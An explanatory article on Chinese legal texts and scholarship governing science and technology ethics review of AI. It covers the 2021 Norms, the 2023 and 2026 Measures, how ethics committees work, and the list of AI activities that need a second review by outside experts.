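# Chinese legal scholarship on science and technology ethics review of AI

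## How China came to have ethics rules for AI

Science and technology ethics (科技伦理) is the Chinese policy term for the values and rules of conduct that people must follow when they do research or develop technology. The definition comes from a policy document that the Communist Party and the central government issued jointly in 2022. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English version, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

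Researchers mostly encounter these ethics through a review, in which a committee reads the plan for a project before it starts and decides whether it can go ahead. In China, ethics review used to be for medicine and the life sciences. The focus widened to research in general as AI and gene editing advanced, according to *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun (Gu Yang, You Pengfei and colleagues, 2023). Universities, institutes and companies must now submit some of their AI work to review. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether and how the ethical norms behind this review should become law.

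In *Ethical governance*, Wang and Xu (2022), two scholars at the University of Science and Technology of China, give a historical account of why ethics problems became frequent in Chinese research. They think this was partly inevitable once science became an institution and a profession. They also blame the drawbacks of learning and catching up late, and point to differences between Chinese and Western ethical cultures. They argue that China needs ethical governance to stay competitive, and don't treat ethics as a brake on research.

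### The ranks of Chinese legal texts

China's laws rank below only its constitution. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes them. Next are administrative regulations, which the State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues. Below them are departmental rules, which ministries issue, normally by numbered order. Below those is a large class of normative documents (规范性文件), which includes notices, guidelines and many texts with "measures" in the title.

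Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, the penalties a text can create depend on its place in this hierarchy. Only a law can create detention as a penalty. An administrative regulation can create any other penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. A departmental rule can create only a warning, a public reprimand or a capped fine, and only where no law or regulation has already set a penalty. A normative document can't create any administrative penalty, but it still matters in practice because ministries direct many of the universities and institutes that receive it, and because it can refer to penalties already set by a higher-ranking text.

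### The 2017 plan and the 2019 principles

On 8 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council also issues administrative regulations, but this was a policy plan and ranked below them. In *论软法的实施机制*, an article on how soft law (rules not backed by state sanctions) takes effect, Shen Kui (2024) notes that the plan discussed the importance and timing of AI ethics norms several times but contained none. In January 2018 a standards institute made a first, rough attempt at such norms in a white paper that named three principles: human interests, transparency, and a match between power and responsibility.

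The office in charge of carrying out the plan then set up the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee. The committee's main job for 2019 was to draft principles, which it published on 17 June as *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance (adjusting the rules as the technology changes). Some of the content is fairly specific. For example, people should be able to withdraw permission to use their personal data, and under the last principle, research should continue on the potential risks of more advanced future AI.

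An expert committee has no power to make law, so the principles fall outside the four ranks. Shen classes them as soft law, along with the norms the same committee wrote two years later.

### The 2021 Norms

The committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021. It wanted to set out its 2019 principles in more detail and to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI, from planning to use. The official text, in the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), has 25 articles, and under Article 25 the norms took effect on publication. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists them as proposed and not yet enacted, which conflicts with Article 25.

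Article 3 contains six basic norms for everyone who deals with AI:

- Improve human welfare. The public interest comes first, and people should respect human rights as well as national and regional ethics.
- Promote fairness and justice. Society as a whole should share the benefits of AI, and providers should offer alternatives to vulnerable groups who need them.
- Protect privacy and security. Those who handle personal information need a lawful and necessary reason, and must respect people's right to know and to consent.
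- Keep AI controllable and trustworthy. People may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and halt a system at any time.
- Strengthen responsibility. Humans are the ones ultimately responsible, and nobody should dodge an inquiry into what went wrong.
- Raise ethical literacy. People should learn about AI ethics and neither understate nor exaggerate the risks.

The committee then added 18 more specific norms, which it divided by type of activity.

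The management norms (Articles 5 to 9) are for people, largely officials, who plan AI strategy, write policies and technical standards, allocate resources, or supervise. They should avoid rushing for quick results, set an example in following AI ethics, monitor risks and build early warning systems, and listen to different groups with a stake in AI. Under Article 7, they must define the limits of their own power and may not use it improperly to harm the rights of people or organisations.

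Under Articles 10 to 13, developers should restrain themselves and refuse AI work that violates ethics. They should also improve the quality of their data, make their systems more transparent, explainable and resistant to interference, and try to avoid bias in data and algorithms.

Suppliers (Articles 14 to 17) must respect market rules, including a ban on using a data or platform monopoly to disrupt competition. They may not sell products that fall short of quality standards. They have to tell users that a product contains AI, state what it can and can't do, and give people a simple way to opt out. They should also study emergency plans and compensation schemes, and be ready to help others intervene in a system that fails.

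Articles 18 to 22 cover users, who should find out what a product does before relying on it. They should respect others' right not to use AI, and may not use it for illegal activities or to endanger national or public security. They should also report security flaws, gaps in the law and regulation that has fallen behind, and learn the skills needed to use AI safely.

The norms list many duties but provide almost no procedures for carrying them out or enforcing them. The phrase "ethics review" appears once, in Article 13, under which developers should "strengthen" it while collecting data and building algorithms. Under Article 10, they should also check their own work (自我审查), which AGORA's English version misleadingly translates as "self-censorship". The committee didn't specify who conducts reviews, what applicants submit, or what happens after a refusal. Articles 14 and 20 prohibit some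 conduct outright but set no penalties for violations. The introduction to CSET's partial translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), also notes the lack of enforcement and punishment.

Article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms of their own. At least one local government has since drawn on the Norms. Chongqing's science bureau cites them among the bases of its own review guidelines, issued in *关于印发《重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引》的通知* (2024), and counts AI management, development, supply and use among the activities that need ethics review. The guidelines are a normative document, so a non-binding text from an expert committee is now part of a local administrative procedure.

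### The 2021 law and the 2022 Opinions

The first high-level text came three months after the Norms. On 24 December 2021 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *Law on Scientific and Technological Progress (2021)* (2021). The law covers science policy as a whole, and ethics is a small part of it. In China Daily's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), Article 98 commits the state to improving its systems for the governance of scientific ethics, and Article 51 requires research institutions to set up a system for managing research integrity and scientific ethics. These provisions give little guidance on how to run a review, but they gave ministries a statute to build on,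 and both later sets of Measures cite this law first among their legal bases.

The Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics followed on 20 March 2022. Two bodies issued them together: the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council. A joint document of this kind is policy from the top of the political system, but it doesn't fit neatly into the hierarchy of legal ranks. In CSET's translation, the Opinions set out five principles for all fields: advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent.

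Its larger contribution was a plan for institutions. The two offices made each work unit (单位, the organisation that carries out the research) responsible for its own ethics, and called for ethics committees in fields such as life science, medicine and AI. They wanted a list of high-risk activities, and outside experts to review the committees' decisions on them. They also listed consequences for violations, which the 2021 Norms lack. Authorities, funders or employers can order someone to stop a project, take back funding, revoke honours, or bar the person from government-funded work for a time, and Party members face Party discipline. The offices also wanted research on legislation for AI, medicine and life science between 2021 and 2025, and important ethics norms written into laws and regulations in good time. That last instruction is part of the background to the scholars' later dispute.

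### The 2023 Measures

According to Gu and colleagues, the texts on science ethics before 2023 were mostly broad guidance, with few provisions that an organisation could apply. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) changed that. The science ministry issued them jointly with nine other bodies under its notice of 7 September 2023, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). The other nine were the ministries for education, industry and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academies for social sciences and for engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science and technology commission of the military. The science ministry published the text on 8 October, and it has been in force since 1 December 2023.

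The Measures created one review procedure for all fields of research, with rules on committees, applications, deadlines and expert reconsideration (a second review by outside experts). CSET's English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, lists the work that needs review: work with human participants or their personal data, work with laboratory animals, and other work that may raise ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project can need review because it uses personal data or because it falls into the last category.

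The 2023 Measures rank as a normative document rather than a departmental rule, though ministries use the title "measures" for both. The former health ministry issued its *涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法* (2016), on ethics review in biomedicine, as Order No. 11, the usual form of a departmental rule. The 2023 text came out under a notice. ShanghaiTech University's *科技伦理相关规范和准则* (2026), a list of ethics rules for its researchers, links to the 2023 text in the normative documents section of the science ministry's website.

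Article 47 lists violations, such as starting a project without approval or forging an approval, but leaves the punishment to whichever authority has jurisdiction under other laws, regulations and provisions. The document's rank helps explain this, because the ministries had no power to create a fine through a normative document.

### The August 2025 draft and the 2026 AI Measures

On 7 August 2025 the industry ministry posted draft ethics rules for AI alone and asked for public comment. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) lists eleven bodies behind the draft. As a draft, it had no legal force. It adapted the 2023 procedure to AI and added service centres that could do the review for organisations without a capable committee of their own.

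The final text has a slightly different name, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), and ten issuers. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists them:

- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission
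- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the People's Bank of China
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Association for Science and Technology

The culture ministry and the financial regulator, which both stood behind the draft, had dropped out, and the education ministry had joined.

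Sources give different dates for the Measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) reports that the departments adopted them on 20 March 2026. SESEC dates their issue to 2 April, and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The departments most likely signed the Measures in March and published them in early April. Under Article 37, the Measures took effect on issue.

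The new rules on AI ethics review seem to have the same rank as the 2023 Measures. SESEC's link to the official text leads to the notices section of the industry ministry's website, and the rules, like the 2023 Measures, set no penalties of their own. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them in full. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The draft had named only the last of these.

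The 2026 AI Measures add to the 2023 Measures rather than replacing them. They cite the earlier text as a basis and adopt many of its articles by number, including those on the duties of committee members. Under Article 35, the earlier text also governs whatever the newer one leaves open, so an AI company has to read the two together.

### Who oversees the system

Three bodies matter most at national level, and the balance between them has shifted. The 2022 Opinions gave the leading role to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which would guide and coordinate the whole system, while the science ministry would run its secretariat. The commission was still approving rules in February 2023. The National Health Commission's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023), a notice on ethics review in medicine, records that the ethics commission examined and passed the rules before the State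 Council consented to them.

By September of that year the commission's role looks smaller. Under Article 40 of the 2023 Measures, the science ministry coordinates ethics supervision nationwide and should hear the commission's professional and academic advice on important matters. A different body, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, is on record as having consented to the Measures.

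Under Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures, the industry ministry now takes charge of AI, with other departments, while the science ministry keeps overall coordination of science ethics. Responsibility for the list of high-risk activities has also shifted. The Opinions had the ethics commission draw up the list, the 2023 Measures had the science ministry publish it, and for AI the industry and science ministries now draw it up with other departments. Other departments supervise review in their own sectors, and provincial authorities supervise it in their own territory. In May 2026 the industry ministry also started a pilot programme. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that it will begin in provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry.

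A national scholarly society for science and technology ethics, which the 2022 Opinions had called for, was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mei said the society would work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice, train people, and connect the natural sciences and engineering with the humanities and social sciences.

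## The ethics committee and what its review decides

An ethics committee has at least seven members and usually sits inside the work unit whose projects it reviews.

### Who needs a committee

Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, requires a work unit to set up an ethics committee if it both works in a field such as life science, medicine or AI and does research that touches an ethically "sensitive" area. Other units with projects to review may choose to set one up.

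The Measures do not define "sensitive", although Article 52 defines "ethical risk" and "minimal risks". A company that writes parcel-sorting software probably has no duty to form a committee, and one that builds a companion chatbot probably does, but neither can confirm this from the text.

Units without a committee and people with no employer must commission a qualified committee elsewhere and get its approval for any project that the Measures cover. Previously, people with no employer had to attach themselves to an institution before they could do research, according to Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin's commentary on the Measures, *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024).

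The August 2025 draft for AI would have changed who needs a committee. Its Article 9 (misprinted as a second "Article 4" in CSET's translation) would have required units "with the necessary prerequisites" to have one, which seems to mean those with enough staff and money. The requirement might therefore have covered a large company with harmless projects but not a small start-up with risky ones.

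The departments dropped this test. Article 9 of the final Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), requires units that do AI work to set up a committee "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures. This is better read as a duty only on units that meet Article 4's conditions, because Article 9 refers to that article and Article 12 provides for units that have no committee. It could also be read as a duty on every AI unit, since the sentence doesn't repeat the word "sensitive". Under the narrower reading, the duty on AI companies still depends on "sensitive", which remains undefined.

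### How an ordinary review works

The person in charge of a project first assesses its ethical risks, using a method that the unit's committee has written. Zhou and colleagues point out that such risks are hard to measure and that few methods exist. The closest model they name is the drug regulator's guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines.

If the project needs review, its leader applies to the committee. For AI, the application describes the algorithms, the source of the data, the testing methods, the expected product and its users. It also contains a risk assessment, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

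Under the draft, applicants also had to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, but the final text mentions only risks from the intended use. The omission is odd because the industry ministry's own explanation of the Measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), gives deepfakes as an example of the growing risks that prompted them, and many harmful deepfakes come from people misusing a general tool. A committee can still raise misuse, but applicants don't have to assess it.

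An ethics committee must include experts in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside its own organization. A committee that reviews AI needs experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed.

Under the 2023 Measures, at least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision, which means four votes out of five or five out of seven. The health authorities' 2023 rules for medical research instead require more than half of all members. Zhou and colleagues think the different rule in the Measures was meant to help new committees and small institutions outside medicine. On a committee of seven, the minimum is four votes under either rule, but on a committee of fifteen, the medical rule requires eight, while the Measures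 require only four if five members attend.

The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, though it can extend this in special cases. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and then review it again, or reject it. The AI text lists all of these except approval with changes, but its list is open-ended, so the committee can probably still choose that option. The text also sets no voting threshold, so the two-thirds rule in the 2023 Measures applies.

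An applicant who disagrees can appeal to the committee that made the decision. Neither text provides for an appeal to anyone else. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for appealing, but for AI the applicant has three working days. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days.

After approval, the committee generally checks on the project at least once a year, or every six months if the project also needed expert reconsideration. It reviews changes to the plan, whether the safeguards are in place, and any new risks. It can suspend or end the project if necessary.

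At least two members, chosen by the chair, can handle low-risk projects, small changes to an approved plan, and follow-up on projects that have changed little without a full committee meeting. If they disagree, have doubts or want to reject a project, it goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours.

### What the committee has to judge

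Article 15 of the 2023 Measures has a paragraph on projects that involve data and algorithms. In CSET's translation, the committee checks that:

- the handling of data, and research on new data technology, comply with national rules on data security and personal information
- plans for monitoring data security risks and responding to emergencies are appropriate
- the design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems follow the principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability
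- the ethical risk assessment and the emergency plans are reasonable
- the measures to protect users' rights and interests are comprehensive and appropriate.

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures gives committees six subjects to focus on:

- **Human wellbeing.** Does the work have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable given its benefits?
- **Fairness.** Are the criteria for choosing training data reasonable, and is the system's design? Has the developer taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨)?
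- **Control.** Can the system cope with open environments, extreme conditions and interference? Can users guide it and step in? Are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
- **Transparency.** Does the developer reasonably disclose what the system is for, how it works and what could go wrong, and use effective techniques to make it more explainable?
- **Traceability.** Do logs or similar records cover the data, algorithms, models and systems at each stage? Are the staff qualified?
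- **Privacy.** Has the developer done enough to protect private data, from collection to use?

The draft had five headings. Privacy wasn't one of them, and human wellbeing shared the last heading with staff qualifications. The departments also loosened the wording. The draft required developers to keep logs so that the faulty stage and the person responsible could be identified when something went wrong. The final text still requires logs but no longer states that purpose.

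None of the six subjects comes with a threshold. A committee must ask whether a developer has taken steps against bias, but nothing in the Measures helps it decide how much bias is too much. According to Liu Yin's report in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about the whole field in November 2026, saying that ethics has principles but no concrete yardsticks, which makes it hard to put into practice.

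More specific guidance has started to appear for some kinds of AI. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that a subcommittee of the national ethics commission released guidelines in August 2026 for research on AI that reads medical scans. Under these guidelines, doctors keep the final decision, an AI output can't serve as the final diagnosis, and researchers may not exaggerate how well a model performs. A committee can check a study plan against rules like these much more easily than against a broad principle such as fairness.

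### Zhao Jingwu's theory of reasonableness review

Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, writes in the abstract of his article *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review in China has become a formality and often exists only on paper. He attributes this to the review's unclear purpose, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague.

His own account of the purpose goes roughly like this:

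1. Ethics review is a way of governing risk, but it rests on social norms that nobody is legally forced to follow.
2. A review based on such norms produces a moral judgement.
3. Ethics review is therefore a reasonableness review (合理性审查), a judgement on whether an innovation is ethically acceptable. Whether it is lawful or safe is a different matter.
4. The state should therefore make review committees compulsory only in sensitive research fields, and authorities should use the results alongside safety risk assessments when they choose how to control a technology.

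Zhao names three situations that call for review: new ways of using AI, projects with significant and abnormal ethical risks, and the work of "gatekeeper" technology companies (usually large platforms that others depend on to reach users). He also wants to separate the ethics committee from the ethics *review* committee. The 2023 Measures treat them as one body and put the word "review" in brackets in its name.

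The rules only partly match this description. Under the 2023 Measures, committees must check that data handling complies with the rules on data security and personal information, which is a legal question. Under the 2026 AI Measures, they also assess whether a system can withstand interference, which is largely a question of safety engineering. In practice, a committee judges lawfulness, safety and ethical acceptability in the same meeting.

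Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, argues that committees shouldn't be doing all of this. In Huang's view, an ethics committee isn't a compliance committee, and someone else should screen projects for legality first so that the committee can spend its time on hard cases the law doesn't settle. This would bring practice closer to Zhao's theory, but neither set of Measures requires this screening.

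The newer text is somewhat closer to Zhao's view. Its privacy criterion is whether protection is adequate, with no mention of compliance with data law. The criteria on risk, design and disclosure also include the word "reasonable" (合理). The legal check remains, however, because the 2023 standards still apply to matters the AI text doesn't cover.

A committee's power to stop a project is a harder problem for Zhao. If review yields only a moral judgement, that judgement is unusually powerful. He could reply that the force of a decision doesn't change the kind of question it answers. A planning board that refuses a building because it's ugly has made a judgement of taste, even though the owner can't build. I think this reply works, but it weakens the last step of the argument.

 

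That step needs a further premise, for example that compulsory review costs more than it's worth when the stakes are low.

The proposal on compulsory committees also adds little to Article 4, which already limits the duty to sensitive areas. It does not define "sensitive", although the three situations could help to do so. The gatekeeper category would be a real change, because it depends on who does the work, while the duty in Article 4 depends on the field and the research. Using review results alongside safety assessments would also be new, because under the Measures a committee's decision determines whether a project goes ahead, and no regulator is required to weigh it together with a safety assessment.

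Splitting the committee in two could also have practical effects. Article 5 of the 2023 Measures makes one committee responsible for advising and training researchers, reviewing their projects and helping to investigate complaints. A unit with no sensitive research might need only the advice and training.

### How committees work in practice

Zhou and colleagues support Zhao's diagnosis but attribute the problem to strict grant deadlines. Many committees can't review applications in substance in time, so they just stamp the form. Some projects don't get a proper review after they win funding either. The commentary gives no figures for how often this happens. If deadlines are the main cause, a clearer theory of what review is for won't fix much.

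The best numbers come from a survey by Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao, published in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (2026). Between May and July 2024, 313 institutions each filled in one questionnaire. The table shows how many institutions had an ethics committee, and how many of those committees had fewer than the minimum seven members.

| Type of institution | Surveyed | Had a committee | Committees with under seven members |
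|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 100% | none reported |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% (17 companies) | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size. Committees at universities, institutes and companies also had few experts in ethics, law and sociology. In interviews, some institutions complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and too few trained reviewers.

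These figures provide little direct evidence about AI companies, because Xia and colleagues sent the questionnaire to institutions that had held national grants in biomedicine and population health. Drug companies mostly rely on hospitals' committees to review their clinical trials, according to Zhou and colleagues, so a company without its own committee may still have had its projects reviewed. The survey also took place less than a year after the 2023 Measures took effect, and well before the AI Measures. For AI, Zhou and colleagues report, again without figures, that most companies had no committee in 2024 and that some organisations knew about the duty and avoided it.

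Expertise remains a problem even in medicine, which has had ethics committees the longest. In an interview in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says that committees vary in their ability to review. He wants committees that lack an expert in a new technology to hire an independent adviser. For medical AI, *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析* (2025) recommends bringing in software engineers and computer scientists.

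In *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究* (2026), Ma Jie thinks the problem is that review is treated as a fixed compliance check while the technology keeps changing. Ma instead draws on reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting judgements about particular cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together. A committee would revise its principles as it learned from cases. That would suit AI, but it would be difficult for a committee that barely has time for a cursory approval.

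### Can a work unit review itself?

A work unit funds and staffs its committee, provides its offices, and often stands to gain from the projects under review. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires the unit to ensure that the committee works independently, but the Measures don't specify who appoints or removes members.

The Measures include some safeguards. The committee must include members from other units, though the Measures don't specify a number. Members must declare conflicts of interest and step aside where the rules require it, and interfering with a review is a violation. The unit must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of forming it and report on its work by 31 March each year.

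The rule on outside members may be weaker for AI. Under the 2023 Measures, the members at a meeting must include the different categories in Article 7, including people from other units. The AI text refers to the categories in its own Article 10, which names experts in technology, applications, ethics and law. Article 10 also adopts the earlier rules on who sits on the committee, but a meeting could arguably go ahead without any outside members.

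Service centres offer an alternative to self-review, but only for units without a capable committee. A company with a capable committee still reviews its own projects. Local or national authorities can set up a centre at an existing organisation, with full-time staff, to review projects for others. In its explanation, the industry ministry presents support for small firms as a way to lower their costs.

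The draft let centres carry out both first reviews and expert reconsiderations, and didn't bar them from doing both for the same project. Article 11 of the final text bars this. It doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it, even though consulting and review are both on the list of services.

By late August 2026 the industry ministry was organising trials of AI ethics review and services in several cities, according to the Beijing News report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of the ministry, is preparing a centre that will both review AI projects and advise companies. The centre would be independent of the companies it reviews, but not of the ministry, which is in charge of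 AI ethics.

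## The AI activities that need a second review by outside experts

Most AI projects can begin once the ethics committee approves them. The few kinds of project on the official reconsideration list also need reconsideration by an expert panel that a government department convenes.

### The list in 2023 and 2026

The list attached to the 2023 Measures has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine: creating new species with a major impact, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genetics of human reproductive cells or early embryos, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological or mental illness. The other three concern AI. In the Chinese text, they cover research and development of:

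- human-machine fusion systems (人机融合系统) that have a fairly strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions, and life and health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that are able to mobilise public opinion and to guide social awareness
- automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy, for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The 2026 list has only these three entries. Their wording in the industry ministry's explanation is identical to that of 2023, though English translations can make it look different. Geopolitechs translates a phrase in the first entry as "significant impact" and CSET translates it as "strong impact", but the Chinese in both years is 较强影响, literally a "fairly strong" effect. The August 2025 draft had the same three entries, so the departments kept the wording through a public consultation. They can change the list whenever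 they see a need.

All three entries cover only research and development. A hospital that buys a finished triage tool doesn't need a second review by outside experts to use it, but the company that develops the tool might.

The ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list, so a body inside the company is usually the first to judge what "fairly strong" or "high degree" means. The company has an interest in interpreting these terms narrowly.

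### What the open terms cover

Neither set of Measures defines the key terms in the list. The applications to products below are interpretation, except where a source is named.

Whether a companion app falls under the first entry depends partly on the meaning of "fusion". The word could cover only devices that connect closely to the body, such as a powered exoskeleton or a headset that reads brain signals, or it could cover any system that a person interacts with closely over time. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, lean towards the wider meaning in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). They think companion robots may fall under this entry because the robots affect people's emotions.

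An app with no body is a harder case, because it's a stretch to call a chat window a fusion of human and machine. But its emotional effect can be strong. Xinhua's report on the ministry's pilot programme lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of AI, and Duan and colleagues observe that text and voice companions often attract more emotional projection than ones with a physical form. The narrow reading could therefore exclude some of the products with the strongest effects, which is a good reason for a cautious developer to apply anyway.

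The second entry depends on what a system can do, whatever its developer intends. A general chatbot that answers political questions for tens of millions of people can probably mobilise opinion and guide social awareness. The same model can do much less in a laboratory with no users. Since the review comes before the work starts, the committee has to guess how large the audience will be.

The list sets no user threshold for its second entry, though Chinese regulators do set thresholds elsewhere. Duan and colleagues explain that under the 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, a provider needs a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Their examples for the second entry are large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders.

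CSET's English translation joins the two abilities with "or", but the Chinese has "and" (和). Read literally, the Chinese text covers only systems that have both.

A **driverless taxi** is the clearest of the four cases. The car makes its own driving decisions, and a mistake could kill someone, so it meets both conditions of the third entry. A remote operator who can stop the car probably doesn't change this, because the car still makes every decision between interventions. Duan and colleagues suggest that industrial robots could also fall under the entry if they make highly autonomous decisions.

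Hospital triage tools clearly pose a health risk, but they vary in autonomy. A tool that sorts the emergency queue by itself probably needs a second review by outside experts, while one that suggests a priority and leaves the decision to a nurse probably doesn't. The second kind resembles the AI in the 2026 guidelines on medical imaging research, which describe the technology as mainly a way to assist doctors.

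The harder case is a busy department where nurses formally make the decisions but accept nearly every suggestion, so that in practice the tool decides. Because the entry refers to a system's *capability* for autonomy, a committee could reasonably consider more than the developer's promise that a nurse will check each result. It could also borrow tests from the imaging guidelines. According to Liu Yin's *从原则倡导到精细指导* (2026), these guidelines call for developers to check that results hold across different devices, hospitals and populations.

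Direct comment from legal scholars on the breadth of the list is hard to find. Zhao Jingwu comes closest by proposing to review projects with "significant and abnormal" ethical risks, but that wording is about as open-ended as the list's. Zhou and colleagues, who write from a medical ethics perspective, count the list and expert reconsideration among the strengths of the 2023 Measures.

### One project from application to follow-up

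Suppose a private video company in Hangzhou wants to develop a new recommendation model for a feed with 50 million users. Its ethics committee decides that the project falls under the second entry. If no exemption applies and nobody extends a deadline, the process could run like this:

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The committee accepts the application | None |
| 31 March | The committee gives a provisional pass | 30 days from acceptance |
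| 6 April | The provincial department receives the company's request for reconsideration | None |
| 6 May | The department sends back the panel's opinion | 30 days from receipt |
| 13 May | The committee makes its final decision | None |
| 12 June | The company registers the project on the national platform | 30 days from approval |
| 13 November | The committee completes its first follow-up review | Generally six months |

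The company can't start until 13 May, just over ten weeks after its application. It must also report on the project by 31 March each year, along with the committee's annual report.

Under Article 22 of the 2026 AI Measures, where an organisation applies depends on who owns or runs it. State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant national department. All others apply to the department their provincial government has put in charge, so the Hangzhou company applies to the one in Zhejiang. If several organisations share a project, the lead organisation applies.

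The company sends the department its original application and the committee's preliminary opinion. The department then forms a panel of technical experts and experts in fields such as ethics and law. The minimum of five members applies to the whole panel, because "no fewer than five" (不少于5人) comes after both groups in the Chinese text. CSET's translation suggests at least five technical experts in addition to the others. The text sets no fixed share for either group. A panel of four engineers and one lawyer might meet the minimum, although the text does seem to expect expertise in ethics as well.

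No member of the company's ethics committee can sit on the panel, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the project. The department can ask a service centre to run the process, as long as the centre didn't carry out the first review.

The panel judges the committee's preliminary opinion and doesn't have to review the project from the beginning. It checks whether the opinion complies with the law and ethics requirements, and whether the committee has assessed the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably, taking account of "technology development needs" and China's actual situation. A panel could therefore accept a somewhat risky project because the technology matters to the country. The panel can question the researchers and the committee if necessary.

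At least two-thirds of all the experts on the panel must support its opinion, whereas an ordinary committee review counts only the members present. An expert who misses the vote therefore makes it harder to reach a decision, whether to approve or refuse.

The committee then decides "on the basis of" the panel's opinion. The Measures don't explicitly require the committee to follow a refusal, but starting a listed project that hasn't passed reconsideration is a violation, so the committee can't usefully overrule the panel. Neither set of Measures gives the company a way to appeal the panel's opinion itself.

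If the ethical risks later change significantly, the company needs a new committee review and another review by outside experts. Routine retraining of the model probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but deciding to use the model to rank political news might.

In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its own review of a listed AI project within 36 hours. The 72-hour limit in the 2023 Measures includes the time for the experts' second review.

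### When another approval can replace reconsideration

A company may not need the outside panel if the state already checks the ethics of the same activity. The 2023 Measures allow this exemption when a listed project is subject to administrative approval or a similar control that includes ethics. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures adds registration and filing to these controls and names three areas where the exemption could apply: deep synthesis (the use of AI to generate or alter media), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. The industry ministry says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies. It removes only the second review, and the committee must still approve the project.

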